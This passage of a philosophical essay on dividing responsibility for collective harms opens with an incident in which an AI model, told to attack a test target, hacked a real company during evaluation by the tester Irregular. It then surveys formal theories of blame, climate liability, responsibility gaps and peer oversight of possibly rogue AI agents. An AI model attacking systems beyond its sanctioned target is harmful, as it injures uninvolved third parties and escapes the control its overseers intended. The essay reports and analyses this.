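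- **Irregular's engineers** chose the name and configured the test. Their chief executive, Dan Lahav, has spoken for them. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he put the incidents down to human error and time pressure, and said that his company had fixed the problem on the same day.
- **The company broken into** controlled only its own security. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* does not identify it and carries no statement from it. Irregular remarked that the domain at the centre of the affair lacked several common security practices, but a householder who leaves a door unlocked isn't to blame for the burglary.
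- **Anthropic, OpenAI and Google** had also given models to Irregular, and each controlled when it told the public about its own incident. As Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, the incidents took place in May and Irregular informed the developers in late July. Google was the last to disclose, in September.

Given these dates, Lahav's "same day" presumably means the day somebody noticed the error, some time after the tests. Irregular was also slow to say how many clients were affected. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether there were others, although on Constantin's account it had already informed Google.

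Meta's statement is good evidence of what caused the incident, but it doesn't settle who was to blame. It identifies the last mistake in the chain and leaves out whether anyone at Meta had asked how the tester would keep the model away from real targets. Meta also called Irregular "independent". Experiments on delegation suggest that people blame someone less for a harm done through an intermediary, so a judge should be wary of letting that word reduce Meta's blame too much.

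Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and agree it with the customer "to prevent future misunderstandings". That suggests both Irregular and its customers could misunderstand the set-up under the earlier arrangements. Irregular also says that it usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which typically involves thousands of simulations. It doesn't say who sets those deadlines, but the developers decide when to release their models, so they may have been able to allow more time.

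At least two of Nissenbaum's other barriers appear here. Calling the error a "misconfiguration" makes it sound like a bug that could have happened to anyone. And in The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Lahav said that the models had made things worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways, which puts some of the blame on the computer. But his company, Irregular, wrote that the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any model, which hardly supports him. The testers had told the models to attack a target, and it was foreseeable that a model with internet access might attack a real one.

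Constantin argues that what happened was one badly configured test, not four laboratories losing control of four models, and so it reflects how a supplier was managed more than what models can do. This fairly corrects some of the more alarming headlines. But managing a supplier is the customer's job, so the question of responsibility returns to Meta and the other three developers.

On Ludwig's view, an inquiry would end with a list of people. It might include the engineer who set the network controls, whoever approved the test without a second check, the managers who accepted the deadlines, and anyone at Meta who could have asked to see the settings. On List's view, both companies could be to blame as well, even if every engineer did reasonable work in the time allowed. A regulator might then require testers to hold a licence, or hold developers responsible for the testers they hire.

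Irregular seems to have faced little commercial pressure so far. In Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*, Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo said the company had lost no clients over the incidents and its relationships with them had strengthened. None of the companies Martin asked would say whether they faced legal action or had heard from the police. According to Bloomberg, Lahav has disclosed few technical details, so outsiders can't yet tell whether anyone at Meta saw the settings before the test began.

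## Working out each contributor's share

An inquiry that has found the companies, officials and engineers behind a harm still has to decide how much each contributed. This is difficult when many acts together do great damage but no single act seems to matter. A driver can say that the planet would be just as warm if he had taken the bus. An engineer on a weapons programme with thousands of staff can say that the others would have finished the bomb without her. Both may be right, but if everyone who took part can say the same, nobody seems to have contributed to the harm.

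### Bandits and torturers

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover illustrated the puzzle in 1975 with a story that Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred tribesmen are eating lunch, and each bandit eats one man's lunch. A week later they come back, hungry but with some moral qualms. They notice that each lunch consists of 100 baked beans and that nobody can tell the difference one bean makes. So each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No bandit has noticeably harmed anyone, yet the villagers are as hungry as the week before.

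Glover thinks the second raid is as bad as the first, because each bandit ate 100 of the village's 10,000 beans, which is a whole lunch. According to Pomona College's lecture notes *Making No Difference* (2019), he concludes that when acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act counts as its fraction of that harm, not as zero. He calls this the principle of divisibility. It applies where each act adds something too small to notice, as with pollution. Elections are different, because one vote past the halfway mark settles the result and further votes add nothing.

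A student mentioned in the notes objected that everyone in Los Angeles adds to the smog but nobody adds much, so a share above zero doesn't prove that anyone did wrong. That is correct, but Glover's principle still rules out the reply that a driver did no harm at all. Glover also warns against what he calls a size illusion. A gift to famine relief may save somebody's life, but people easily deny this because the gift makes no significant difference to the famine.

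Derek Parfit made the puzzle harder in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Sanchez (2014) quotes in *Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"*. A thousand torturers each used to inflict severe pain on a different victim. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Unlike stolen beans, which can be counted, a severe pain may not be divisible into thousandths. If a victim can't tell that the switch has been turned once more, perhaps that turn hasn't added to his pain.

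Parfit was sure that the torturers act wrongly, and he offered two explanations. Harms too small to perceive may still count, and an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987), who had the victims of Chernobyl and Bhopal in mind, agreed that people should not ignore such acts but found Parfit's main arguments for this highly questionable. Parfit soon gave up the second explanation. In an unpublished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "we never need to appeal to" the effects of what people do together. He now thought that only individuals make decisions and deserve blame, so it is enough to ask what each person should have done on the evidence available at the time.

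### Kagan's expected effects

The philosopher Shelly Kagan developed this individual approach in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). He imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens a farm raises and kills, but every 25th purchase triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is the suffering of one chicken.

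In general, if *n* people act and together cause a total harm *B* and a total benefit *g*, each act has an expected harm of *B*/*n* and an expected benefit of *g*/*n*. If the total harm outweighs the total benefit, each act's expected harm also outweighs its expected benefit.

This gives the same number as Glover's equal division, but Kagan rejects equal division as mere bookkeeping. Suppose five people rescue 25 others when four rescuers would have been enough. Equal division credits each rescuer with five lives, so the fifth could justify joining the rescue instead of saving someone else who was dying nearby, even though her help saved nobody.

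Climate change may suit Kagan's approach well. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, treats it as having several tipping points at unknown positions, so any tonne of carbon dioxide has some tiny chance of crossing one. But the approach depends on that chance being about 1 in *n*, and it may be much smaller. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against Kagan and others that it often is, because businesses keep enough slack to absorb small changes in demand. If the butcher orders the same amount every week and throws away what he doesn't sell, one purchase has hardly any effect, even in expectation.

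Kagan's method fits nuclear arsenals less well. A technician who services one of a state's 4,000 warheads knows that the state could destroy its enemies without that warhead. The expected effect of her work on the danger is close to zero, and the same is true for each of her colleagues. Applied to each person separately, Kagan's method would then clear nearly everyone who maintains the arsenal.

Kagan argues that some switch must make a difference even in the torturers' case, because if the victim were asked after every turn whether he felt worse than at the start, his answer would eventually have to change. The Canadian philosopher Julia Nefsky objects that the answer can change without any change in the pain, since "worse" has no sharp boundary. Mattias Gunnemyr similarly objects that the victim may not be able to perceive the step at which he crosses such a threshold, and that Kagan himself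 assumes only perceptible changes matter. These objections seem strong, because Kagan has shown only that the victim's reports must change, not that one particular torturer hurt him.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky rejects the assumption, shared by Kagan and the people he is answering, that an act which makes no difference cannot help to bring about an outcome. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), a guest post on the blog Philosop-her, she uses the example of voting for Hillary Clinton. Voters often think of their vote as real progress towards their candidate winning, even though they don't expect to cast the deciding one, and Nefsky thinks they are right. In her view, an act can help to bring about an outcome if the outcome could still fail to happen partly because too few people act in this way.

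The condition matters because, as Nefsky stresses, not every causal contribution helps. A vote cast after the candidate has won adds to her total but doesn't help her win. Similarly, a torturer who refuses to press his button helps the victims as long as enough of the others might still refuse. If the other 999 have already pressed theirs, he can't help by refusing.

In *What is the point of helping?*, James Fanciullo doubts that this gives people a reason to act. He argues that the account has unacceptable results in some cases, and that even if people do have a reason to act when they can't make a difference, it isn't the one Nefsky identifies. One can also ask why helping should matter if it leaves the victims no better off.

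An inquiry could also use the account to show that somebody's act mattered but not how much, so a family that insulates its roof and a government that closes a coal plant both count only as helping. The account is also lenient towards latecomers. A company that begins drilling once dangerous warming is certain has not helped to cause the danger in Nefsky's sense, although it has added to the gas in the air.

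### Complicity through membership

Another approach holds people responsible for what they take part in, whether or not their own contribution makes a difference. Christopher Kutz's main example in *Complicity* (2000) is the firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. Hundreds of Allied aircraft took part, and the city would have burned much the same if any one crew had stayed at home. Kutz still holds each airman accountable, because each intentionally took part in a common project of destroying the city.

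This works well for weapons programmes and launch crews, whose members know what they have joined, but badly for drivers, who have no common project. Hormio (2017), in *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, therefore extends the idea to consumers and polluters, who she says have something close to an intention to participate. But she warns that complicity is a form of liability and doesn't always imply guilt. Sometimes the right response is only regret at having been part of something bad.

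Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, does not require a shared intention. She imagines ten strangers in a subway car, each holding a strap. Without their knowledge, their combined weight is slowly tightening a rope around an innocent person's neck. Once they find out, each should let go if possible, although nobody's weight alone is enough to kill the victim and nobody can save the victim alone. Placani thinks the same would be true of a billion passengers. On her view, people who knowingly add avoidable emissions belong to a group that does harm, and they should leave it by emitting less.

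She adopts a cut-off from the philosopher Elizabeth Cripps. A person belongs to the harmful group only if they emit more than the amount that would do no harm if everyone emitted it. This excludes the subsistence farmer, which is a clear improvement on blaming humanity. But a commuter and an oil minister both exceed the cut-off, and both count equally as members. Deciding how much to blame each of them, or how much each should pay, requires a measure of their individual shares.

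### The but-for test

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which a person's act counts as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If a factory poisons a stream and a girl downstream dies from drinking the water, the factory's waste counts as a cause of her death because she would have lived without it.

The test fails when causes are redundant. In an example from *Reasons and Persons* that Parfit took up again in 1988, two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. He would still have died if either man had not fired, so by the but-for test neither shot caused his death. Courts often make an exception in such cases. If two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, a court may hold each person who started a fire responsible.

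Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give a version in which one act comes first. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though Billy's would have broken it without her. Billy is like the rival who would have built the weapon anyway. Whether having such a rival excuses anybody is a separate question from who caused the outcome.

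The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern use a looser test that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. Roughly, an act is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it after some change in what the others did. If Billy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause. The full definition adds conditions that exclude Billy's throw, because his rock arrived too late.

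### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern use this looser test to define a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of changes needed before that person's act would decide the outcome. Anyone whose act was not a cause gets 0.

Suppose a candidate wins a committee's vote by 11 to 0. No single member could have changed the result by switching sides. But if five of the others had voted the other way, the vote would have been 6 to 5, and that member's vote would have decided it. So *k* is 5, and each member's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote really was 6 to 5, *k* is 0 for each of the six in the majority, so their degree is 1, while the five who voted against have 0. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, each member's degree would be 1/501.

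The same method applies to dangerous technology. Suppose five developers each release a system and a disaster follows. Each developer's degree of responsibility depends on how many of these systems would have been enough to cause the disaster.

| Systems enough for the disaster | Changes needed (*k*) | Degree of each developer | Sum of the five degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/4 | 1¼ |
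| 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 1⅔ |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2½ |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

If any one system was enough, the other four developers would have had to hold back before the fifth one's decision mattered, so each has 1/5. If the disaster required all five systems, each developer could have prevented it alone by holding back, and each has 1. (Being able to prevent an outcome whatever the others do is also called counterfactual responsibility.)

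The degrees add up to 1 in the first row only by coincidence. They measure how close each person's act came to deciding the outcome, and several people can be close at the same time. In the vote won by 6 to 5, each of the six could have changed the result by voting the other way, and the others' power to do the same did not reduce theirs. The degrees therefore shouldn't be used to split a bill. If the five developers in the last row had done $100 million of damage, multiplying that by each one's degree would charge them $500 million in total.

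The number is close to a measure of redundancy, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using it that way to check computer systems. If three parts of a system each have a degree of 1/3 for keeping it running, the system can survive the failure of any two. This is useful to an engineer designing a backup, but it is a problem for assigning blame, because each person's degree falls as more people join in. In the first row of the table, a sixth developer would lower it from 1/5 to 1/6. The ten killers in Ludwig's example could lower theirs by recruiting more friends, which is the result Ludwig wanted to rule out.

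The number also doesn't reflect the size of each contribution. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern considers two voters who control blocks of votes and both back the winner. One has enough votes to win alone, so his degree is 1. The other becomes decisive only if the first splits his votes evenly between the candidates. If the rules allow that, the split counts as one change, and the second voter's degree is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if he controlled one vote and the first voter controlled 1,000. If applied carelessly to emissions, the method could give a tiny country half as much responsibility as a huge one.

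The degrees of responsibility also depend heavily on what an inquiry counts as a single change. If five companies employ 20,000 people, counting each employee's decision separately would make the degrees far smaller. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of either 1 or 1/2, depending on whether one may imagine that Billy, who never misses, throws and misses. An inquiry that uses the formula should therefore publish its list of actors and choices along with the result.

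Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what the person knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. As far as each knew, he had a 1 in 10 chance of being the killer, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If a doctor gives a patient a fatal drug, his degree of blame depends on whether it is based on what he knew or what he should have known, and Chockler and Halpern leave that choice to the court. Their definitions also leave out intentions and alternatives. By these definitions, President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they say that judging his decision morally requires looking at what else he could have done.

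### Fishermen who expect the worst

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) compare what a person did with everything else the person could have done, and ask how much the best alternative would have lowered the chance of the harm. They assign less blame if that alternative would have required a large sacrifice. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself, Bob deserves little blame for Tom's death.

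Their hardest case is a fishing community whose stock will collapse if more than a couple of boats overfish. All of them overfish, and the stock collapses. Suppose there are 20 boats, and one fisherman is 98 per cent sure that at least three of the others will overfish whatever he does. Limiting his catch would have lowered the chance of a collapse by at most 2 percentage points, so his blameworthiness is at most 0.02. That is less than the 0.05 he would get from an equal division, and the cost of a smaller catch lowers it further. If the other fishermen had the same expectation, the blameworthiness of all 20 adds up to at most 0.4, even though together they caused the collapse and could easily have avoided it.

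Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this "somewhat disconcerting". They point out that the fishermen, treated as a single agent, have a blameworthiness close to 1, because together they could have fished less and kept the stock. They suggest that Chockler and Halpern's formula might help to divide this blame among the members, but leave that to further research. Three boats are enough for a collapse, so 17 others would have had to hold back before any one boat mattered, and each fisherman's degree of responsibility would be 1/18. That is close to an equal share, but it comes from the number of boats beyond the three needed for a collapse, not from dividing the collective's blame.

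Treating the fishermen as one agent is also only a supposition unless they have a cooperative or some other way of deciding together. A better reply comes from the definition itself, which compares a person's act with every available alternative. Besides limiting his own catch, a fisherman could call a meeting. If a meeting had a 30 per cent chance of producing an agreement that saved the stock, and he never called one, his blameworthiness is about 0.3 before any allowance for cost. For a nuclear-armed state, the corresponding alternative to disarming alone might be a serious offer to negotiate. Distrust of the others is therefore a weaker defence than it first seems, provided that somebody could have spoken to them.

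### Chevron's share of the heat

Climate scientists now calculate shares of real damage. Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin did so in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, which appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. They took each fossil fuel producer's emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, from data of the Carbon Majors kind, and then worked in three steps:

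1. They ran a simple climate model with all historical emissions and again with one company's emissions left out. The difference is that company's effect on global temperature.
2. They converted this into a difference in the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each region.
3. They used past records of heat and economic growth to estimate how much income each region had lost.

Callahan and Mankin estimated that emissions linked to Chevron very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. Their central estimate for 111 producers together was about $28 trillion. Tropical regions, which have emitted little, suffered disproportionate losses. They concluded that science is no longer an obstacle to bringing claims for such losses to court.

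Leaving out one company is a but-for test that measures how much harm would have happened without that company, rather than whether harm would have happened at all. This avoids the problem of the 11 to 0 vote, because less carbon dioxide means less heat even if every other company carries on. Where damage builds up gradually, the driver's claim that he made no difference is probably false, and the same claim from a large producer is certainly false.

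The shares found by leaving out one company at a time still may not add up to the total damage. Suppose damage rises with the square of warming, and two companies each cause one degree. Together they do four units of damage. With only one of them, the damage would be one unit, so each company's share is three units, and the shares add up to six. To make them pay for exactly four units, a court would need another rule, such as dividing the damage in proportion to emissions.

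The third step is the weakest. Chevron's upper figure is more than four times its lower one, and economists disagree about whether a hot year reduces income temporarily or slows growth for much longer. Errors in one country's data can also distort estimates of this kind. In December 2025 *Nature* retracted a different, widely cited study of climate damage after critics showed how much its results depended on faulty data for Uzbekistan. Callahan and Mankin's figures cover only heat, so they understate total climate damage, but they also don't subtract what people gained from using the fuel. The study is good evidence that Chevron's products did very large harm, but like Carbon Majors it doesn't settle how much of that harm the producer should be held responsible for.

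### Several states and one injury

Some governments raised the same difficulty before the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, after the General Assembly asked it what states owe one another over climate change. They argued that a harm with so many contributors could not be traced to any one of them. The court unanimously disagreed in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. It said that science can determine each state's total contribution to emissions, past and present, and that an injured state may separately hold responsible each state that broke its obligations, even when others contributed to the harm.

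According to the court, a state does wrong by breaking its duty to protect the climate, not by emitting as such. It might break that duty by failing to regulate the companies under its control, and the court mentioned fossil fuel subsidies and exploration licences as other possible breaches. So a large emitter that took all the care the law required might owe nothing, while a smaller one that took none might owe something.

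To get compensation, an injured state must also show what the court called "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage. It must first show that climate change caused a particular flood or drought, which science can help with. It must then show how far the damage is due to the state it is claiming against, which a court would have to decide case by case. The court thought this harder than with a local source of pollution, but not impossible.

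The International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change gave no formula for dividing compensation among states. In a 2022 judgment on what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for damage in a war with many participants, the court had said that one contributor may sometimes have to pay for the whole injury, and that in other situations a court should divide it. A state that broke its obligations and produced 2 per cent of emissions might therefore face a claim for 2 per cent of another state's losses or, in principle, for far more. The 2025 opinion is not binding, so it does not itself require any state to pay. An injured state would first have to bring a case before a court with the power to hear it.

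## Checking whether anyone is left responsible

After working out each contributor's share, investigators may still find that everyone has a plausible defence and nobody is to blame for the harm as a whole. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, or sometimes a responsibility void. Whether there is a gap always depends on which definition of responsibility the investigators are using.

In *The Problem of Many Hands*, van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011) use climate change as their example and propose to define that problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that one may consider morally problematic. On this definition, a gap isn't always a problem. If unforeseeable rain sets off a landslide, nobody is to blame, and nothing has gone wrong with the way people assign blame. Van de Poel and his colleagues suggest that whether a gap is morally problematic depends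 on why people distribute responsibility, and so partly on whether they are looking back or forward.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* quotes the narrower definition from a later book by van de Poel and others, in which a group is responsible but none of its members is. Global warming might not count as a problem of many hands under that definition, because humanity is a poor candidate for the responsible group, but it can count under the 2011 definition.

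*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* gives global warming as an example of both a backward-looking and a forward-looking problem. A gap in blame for past harm can sometimes be left alone. Someone who heated a house with coal in 1900 could hardly have known what the smoke would do to the climate, so perhaps nobody is to blame for that part of the warming. This is unsatisfying, but blaming an innocent person would be worse. Gaps in duties usually do have to be filled. If every government carries out the cuts assigned to it, but together these come to half of what is needed, the remaining emissions still warm the planet, even if everyone is blameless.

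### Three firms on a river

Most of the formal work on responsibility gaps uses a strict definition called counterfactual responsibility. It starts from the principle, which Harry Frankfurt stated and criticised in 1969, that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Computer scientists who study joint decisions usually take "could have avoided" to mean that the person had, at some point, a way to prevent the outcome whatever the others did.

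Suppose three firms on a river decide at the same moment whether to discharge their waste, and the fish die if at least two of them do. All three discharge it and the fish die. The first firm could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, because the other two could still have killed them if it had held back. The same is true of the second and the third. On this definition nobody is responsible, even though the three firms together killed the fish.

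The result is the same if only two of them discharge their waste. Either firm would have saved the fish by holding back, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. But neither is counterfactually responsible, because the definition requires that a firm could have guaranteed the fish's survival, and the third firm might have polluted too. When firms act at the same time, a single firm can guarantee their survival only if killing the fish requires waste from every firm.

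The definition works even less well for nuclear war. Nine states could start one, so no president can guarantee that there will be none. Under the definition, a president who ordered an unprovoked first strike would therefore not be responsible for the fact that a nuclear war occurred. Describing the outcome more narrowly avoids this problem, because the president could certainly have prevented this particular strike.

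### Keys, deans and committees

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) applies the definition to the launch procedure for American Minuteman missiles. Only the president can authorise a launch. Two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are 12 feet apart so that one person can't turn both. If the missiles are launched, all three are counterfactually responsible, because each could have prevented the launch. The three officers who had a say on the submarine B-59 would have been in the same position.

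But if an enemy attacks the United States with nuclear weapons and the president orders no retaliation, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the absence of a strike, because the president can't make the officers turn their keys. This gap in responsibility also appears if the president gives the order and an officer refuses. Anyone worried about human survival should be glad to accept the gap, because it comes from a system in which any one of three people can stop a launch and nobody can guarantee one.

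Naumov and Tao then ask which procedures have no gap for either answer when the decision is yes-or-no and everyone can see all the earlier moves. They prove that these are exactly the "elected dictatorships", in which, however the process unfolds, there is a point where one person, not necessarily the same one each time, can guarantee whichever answer they choose. Part of the reason is that two people can't both have the power to guarantee opposite answers at the same moment, because they might both use it.

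In one of their examples, a dean may either decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member is ever responsible, because none can settle the vote alone. The dean is always responsible, even after delegating an unpopular decision, because the dean could have settled it personally. In another example, the vice president breaks ties in a senate of two members. If the senators agree, neither could have secured the opposite result, so nobody is responsible for the decision.

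The definition has to change when people can't see the earlier moves. If Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob draws the short one, he could have avoided it by picking the other, but he didn't know which was which. Naumov and Tao therefore look for a definition that holds people responsible only if they also knew how to prevent the outcome. With that requirement, the gap-free procedures fall strictly between two versions of elected dictatorship.

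Two earlier results are about votes on the reasons for a decision, such as the three directors' separate votes on a project's benefit and its safeguards. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2018) used a different definition of responsibility and allowed for probabilities. According to Naumov and Tao, Braham and van Hees proved that if such a vote has no gaps, it must either be a dictatorship or fragment responsibility, so that different people are responsible for different aspects of the outcome. The engineers might be responsible for the safeguards and the economists for the estimated benefit, and an inquiry might still find no one responsible for starting the project.

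Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte (2022) defined responsibility by whether people had made their best effort. They worked out exactly which votes of this kind have no responsibility gaps, without referring to dictators. A standard like theirs can be demanding. Brown, the director who expected the safeguards to fail, might be responsible under it because he voted honestly on the benefit when a dishonest vote could have stopped the project.

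### Taking turns and dividing control

People can also act one after another. If the three firms take turns and each can see what the earlier ones did, the fish die in the following cases.

| First firm | Second firm | Third firm | Who could have guaranteed the fish's survival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollutes | Pollutes | Either | Nobody |
| Pollutes | Holds back | Pollutes | Third firm |
| Holds back | Pollutes | Pollutes | Second and third firms |

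Taking turns makes the gap smaller but doesn't close it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) studies procedures like this, in which each person acts once in a fixed order, and finds many that have no gaps and aren't dictatorships. This doesn't contradict the theorem about elected dictatorships, because the paper looks only for someone responsible for the bad outcome, not for someone responsible for a clean river.

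The order in which people choose can also decide how many of them are responsible. In one of their examples, a dance team must send a man and a woman in costumes of the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles forget to consult one another, turn up in red, white and blue, and are disqualified. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so none of them is responsible. If Ann had chosen first, either man could have matched her, so both men would be responsible. If she had chosen last, she could have matched either man, so she alone would be responsible.

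Sometimes no order helps. In many US states a board and the governor must both agree before a prisoner on death row receives clemency. If the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it, but the governor might still have refused if the board had agreed, so neither could have guaranteed that the prisoner would live. Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking for gaps is computationally very hard when a compact formula describes the procedure, so there is probably no quick test for a complicated set of rules.

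Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, close responsibility gaps by changing who controls which decision. In their example, three factories put waste into three lakes, and two loads in the same lake kill its fish. The first factory must use lake A or B, the second B or C, and the third C or A. If they choose at the same time, no factory alone can protect all the fish. If they take turns, six of the eight possible sequences of choices kill fish. The third factory could have prevented the harm in two of these six, but no factory could have in the other four.

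The responsibility gap closes if one company owns the second and third factories, but not if it owns the first two. An owner of the second and third can see where the first load went and use the other two lakes, so it is responsible whenever fish die. This result depends on counting fish deaths in any lake as the harm. If only lake B mattered, the first factory could have protected it by dumping in A, at the risk of killing the fish there.

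The paper's main idea, peer oversight, is that at least *k* agents should be responsible for every harmful outcome. In a version with six factories, four loads kill a lake, and a single AI agent initially directs all the dumping. Dividing the factories among three AI agents makes two of them responsible for any harm, because after the first three loads there are always two that could still have prevented it. But two agents are enough if one directs the first three factories and the other directs the last three. Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever some division of control makes at least *k* agents responsible for every harm, dividing control among just *k* agents can do the same. When *k* is 2, one rogue agent can't cause the harm unless another agent also fails to prevent it.

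Their theorem assumes that somebody can reassign control at will. A company can do that with its own software, but nobody can do it with the Russian and American arsenals. Reassigning control doesn't always work even in theory, since no division of the original three factories makes two parties responsible for every harm.

So some procedures close a gap by concentrating power, as with the dean and the company that owns two factories, while others give several people the power to stop the harm. In one paper, Naumov and Jiang call the shared responsibility that results from the second method a defect, because people may blame one another or wait for somebody else to act, but in another, Naumov and Mohsen call it a safety net. For weapons, the safety-net view seems better, since few people would feel safer if a single ruler controlled all the world's warheads, even though that would leave no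 gap.

### Two drivers and no rule of the road

Responsibility can be defined without requiring a guarantee. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021) measure how far a person's choice raised the probability of harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. They list conditions, or axioms, that such a measure might satisfy. A choice should score 0 if it is certain to end well and every alternative is certain to end badly, and 1 if it is certain to end badly and every alternative is certain to end well. A choice should also score the same in any two situations the person can't tell apart.

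No measure satisfies all three. Hiller and colleagues show this with two autonomous vehicles, but the argument also works with human drivers. Two drivers are heading towards each other, and they avoid a crash only if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right. The first driver has already chosen, but the second can't see which way. If the first chose left, swerving left is safe for the second and must count as 0. If the first chose right, swerving left causes a crash and must count as 1. But the second driver can't tell these situations apart, so swerving left must count the same in both.

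A similar conflict arises over who is responsible for the crash. One might want some person or group to be at least partly responsible for every bad outcome that people could have avoided, so that there are no voids. One might also want everyone to have some course of action that is sure to keep them free of responsibility. No measure of responsibility can meet both demands if it must treat a person's choices the same way in situations the person can't tell apart. The drivers had no reason to prefer either side. If a driver is responsible for going left into a crash, he would have been just as responsible for going right into one, so neither of his two options was sure to keep him free of responsibility. If neither driver is responsible, no one is responsible for a crash that could have been avoided.

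Hiller and colleagues offer a measure for each side of this choice. One measures any risk a person might have avoided, and each driver scores 1 whichever way he turns. The other measures negligence, which is risk beyond that of the least risky option, and both drivers score 0.

For the three firms on the river, the two measures give the same result. A firm that discharges its waste might be adding the fatal second load, and it could have avoided that risk by holding back, so every polluting firm gets 1 on both measures and a firm that holds back gets 0. The gap came entirely from requiring a guarantee. When the factories among the lakes choose at the same time, they are more like the drivers, because each has to dump its waste somewhere and either lake may turn out to be the wrong one. A nuclear-armed government may claim to be in that position too, if it thinks disarming is as dangerous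 as staying armed.

Countries solved the drivers' problem by passing laws about which side to drive on. Where everyone must keep right, the driver who swerves left is responsible for the crash, so nobody needs a better measure of blame.

The measures also apply to repeated risks. If an operator ignores a machine's warning when there is a 90 per cent chance of disaster, his responsibility is 0.9. If he ignores the warning again, his responsibility rises to 0.99, because the second choice adds nine-tenths of the remaining 0.1. Repairing the machine afterwards doesn't lower it. By the same arithmetic, a government that accepted an avoidable 1 per cent risk of nuclear war every year would reach about 0.4 after 50 years, even if no war had happened.

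Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, deliberately proposed measures that may assign too much responsibility rather than too little. They thought the correct measure probably lies somewhere in between. To stop people from using calculations to avoid responsibility, they don't accept beliefs about what others will do as a reason to lower it. The fisherman's responsibility is therefore not reduced by his being 98 per cent sure that his neighbours will overfish. That is an improvement, but their climate example treats humanity as one agent choosing whether to heat the earth, so it can't show how to assign responsibility among the states and firms that actually choose.

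### Learning machines

Some writers use "responsibility gap" for a different worry, that whatever caused the harm isn't a moral agent. Andreas Matthias made the best-known claim of this kind in 2004. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) summarises his argument that no human being can be responsible for what a learning machine does, because nobody can predict it, even in principle. Daniel Tigard (2021) denied that technology creates any such gap.

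Matthias infers too quickly that a harm is unforeseeable because the act that causes it is unpredictable. The owner of a young dog can't predict when it will bite, but he can foresee that it might, and he can put it on a lead. Similarly, somebody who releases a system knowing that its behaviour is unpredictable has already foreseen the main danger. Tigard seems right about such cases. Matthias's claim is more plausible when nobody had any reason to expect that kind of harm.

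Tibebu and Shemtaga, whose paper is a preprint from April 2026, claim to have turned this philosophical worry into a theorem. They consider groups in which people and AI systems influence one another in a loop, as when a doctor acts on a program's advice and feeds new diagnoses back into it. They set four requirements for dividing responsibility among the members:

- Only those who had a causal effect on the outcome may have a share.
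- Nobody's share may be larger than the probability they could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew and did.
- At least one member must have a share that isn't trivial.
- The shares must add up to 1.

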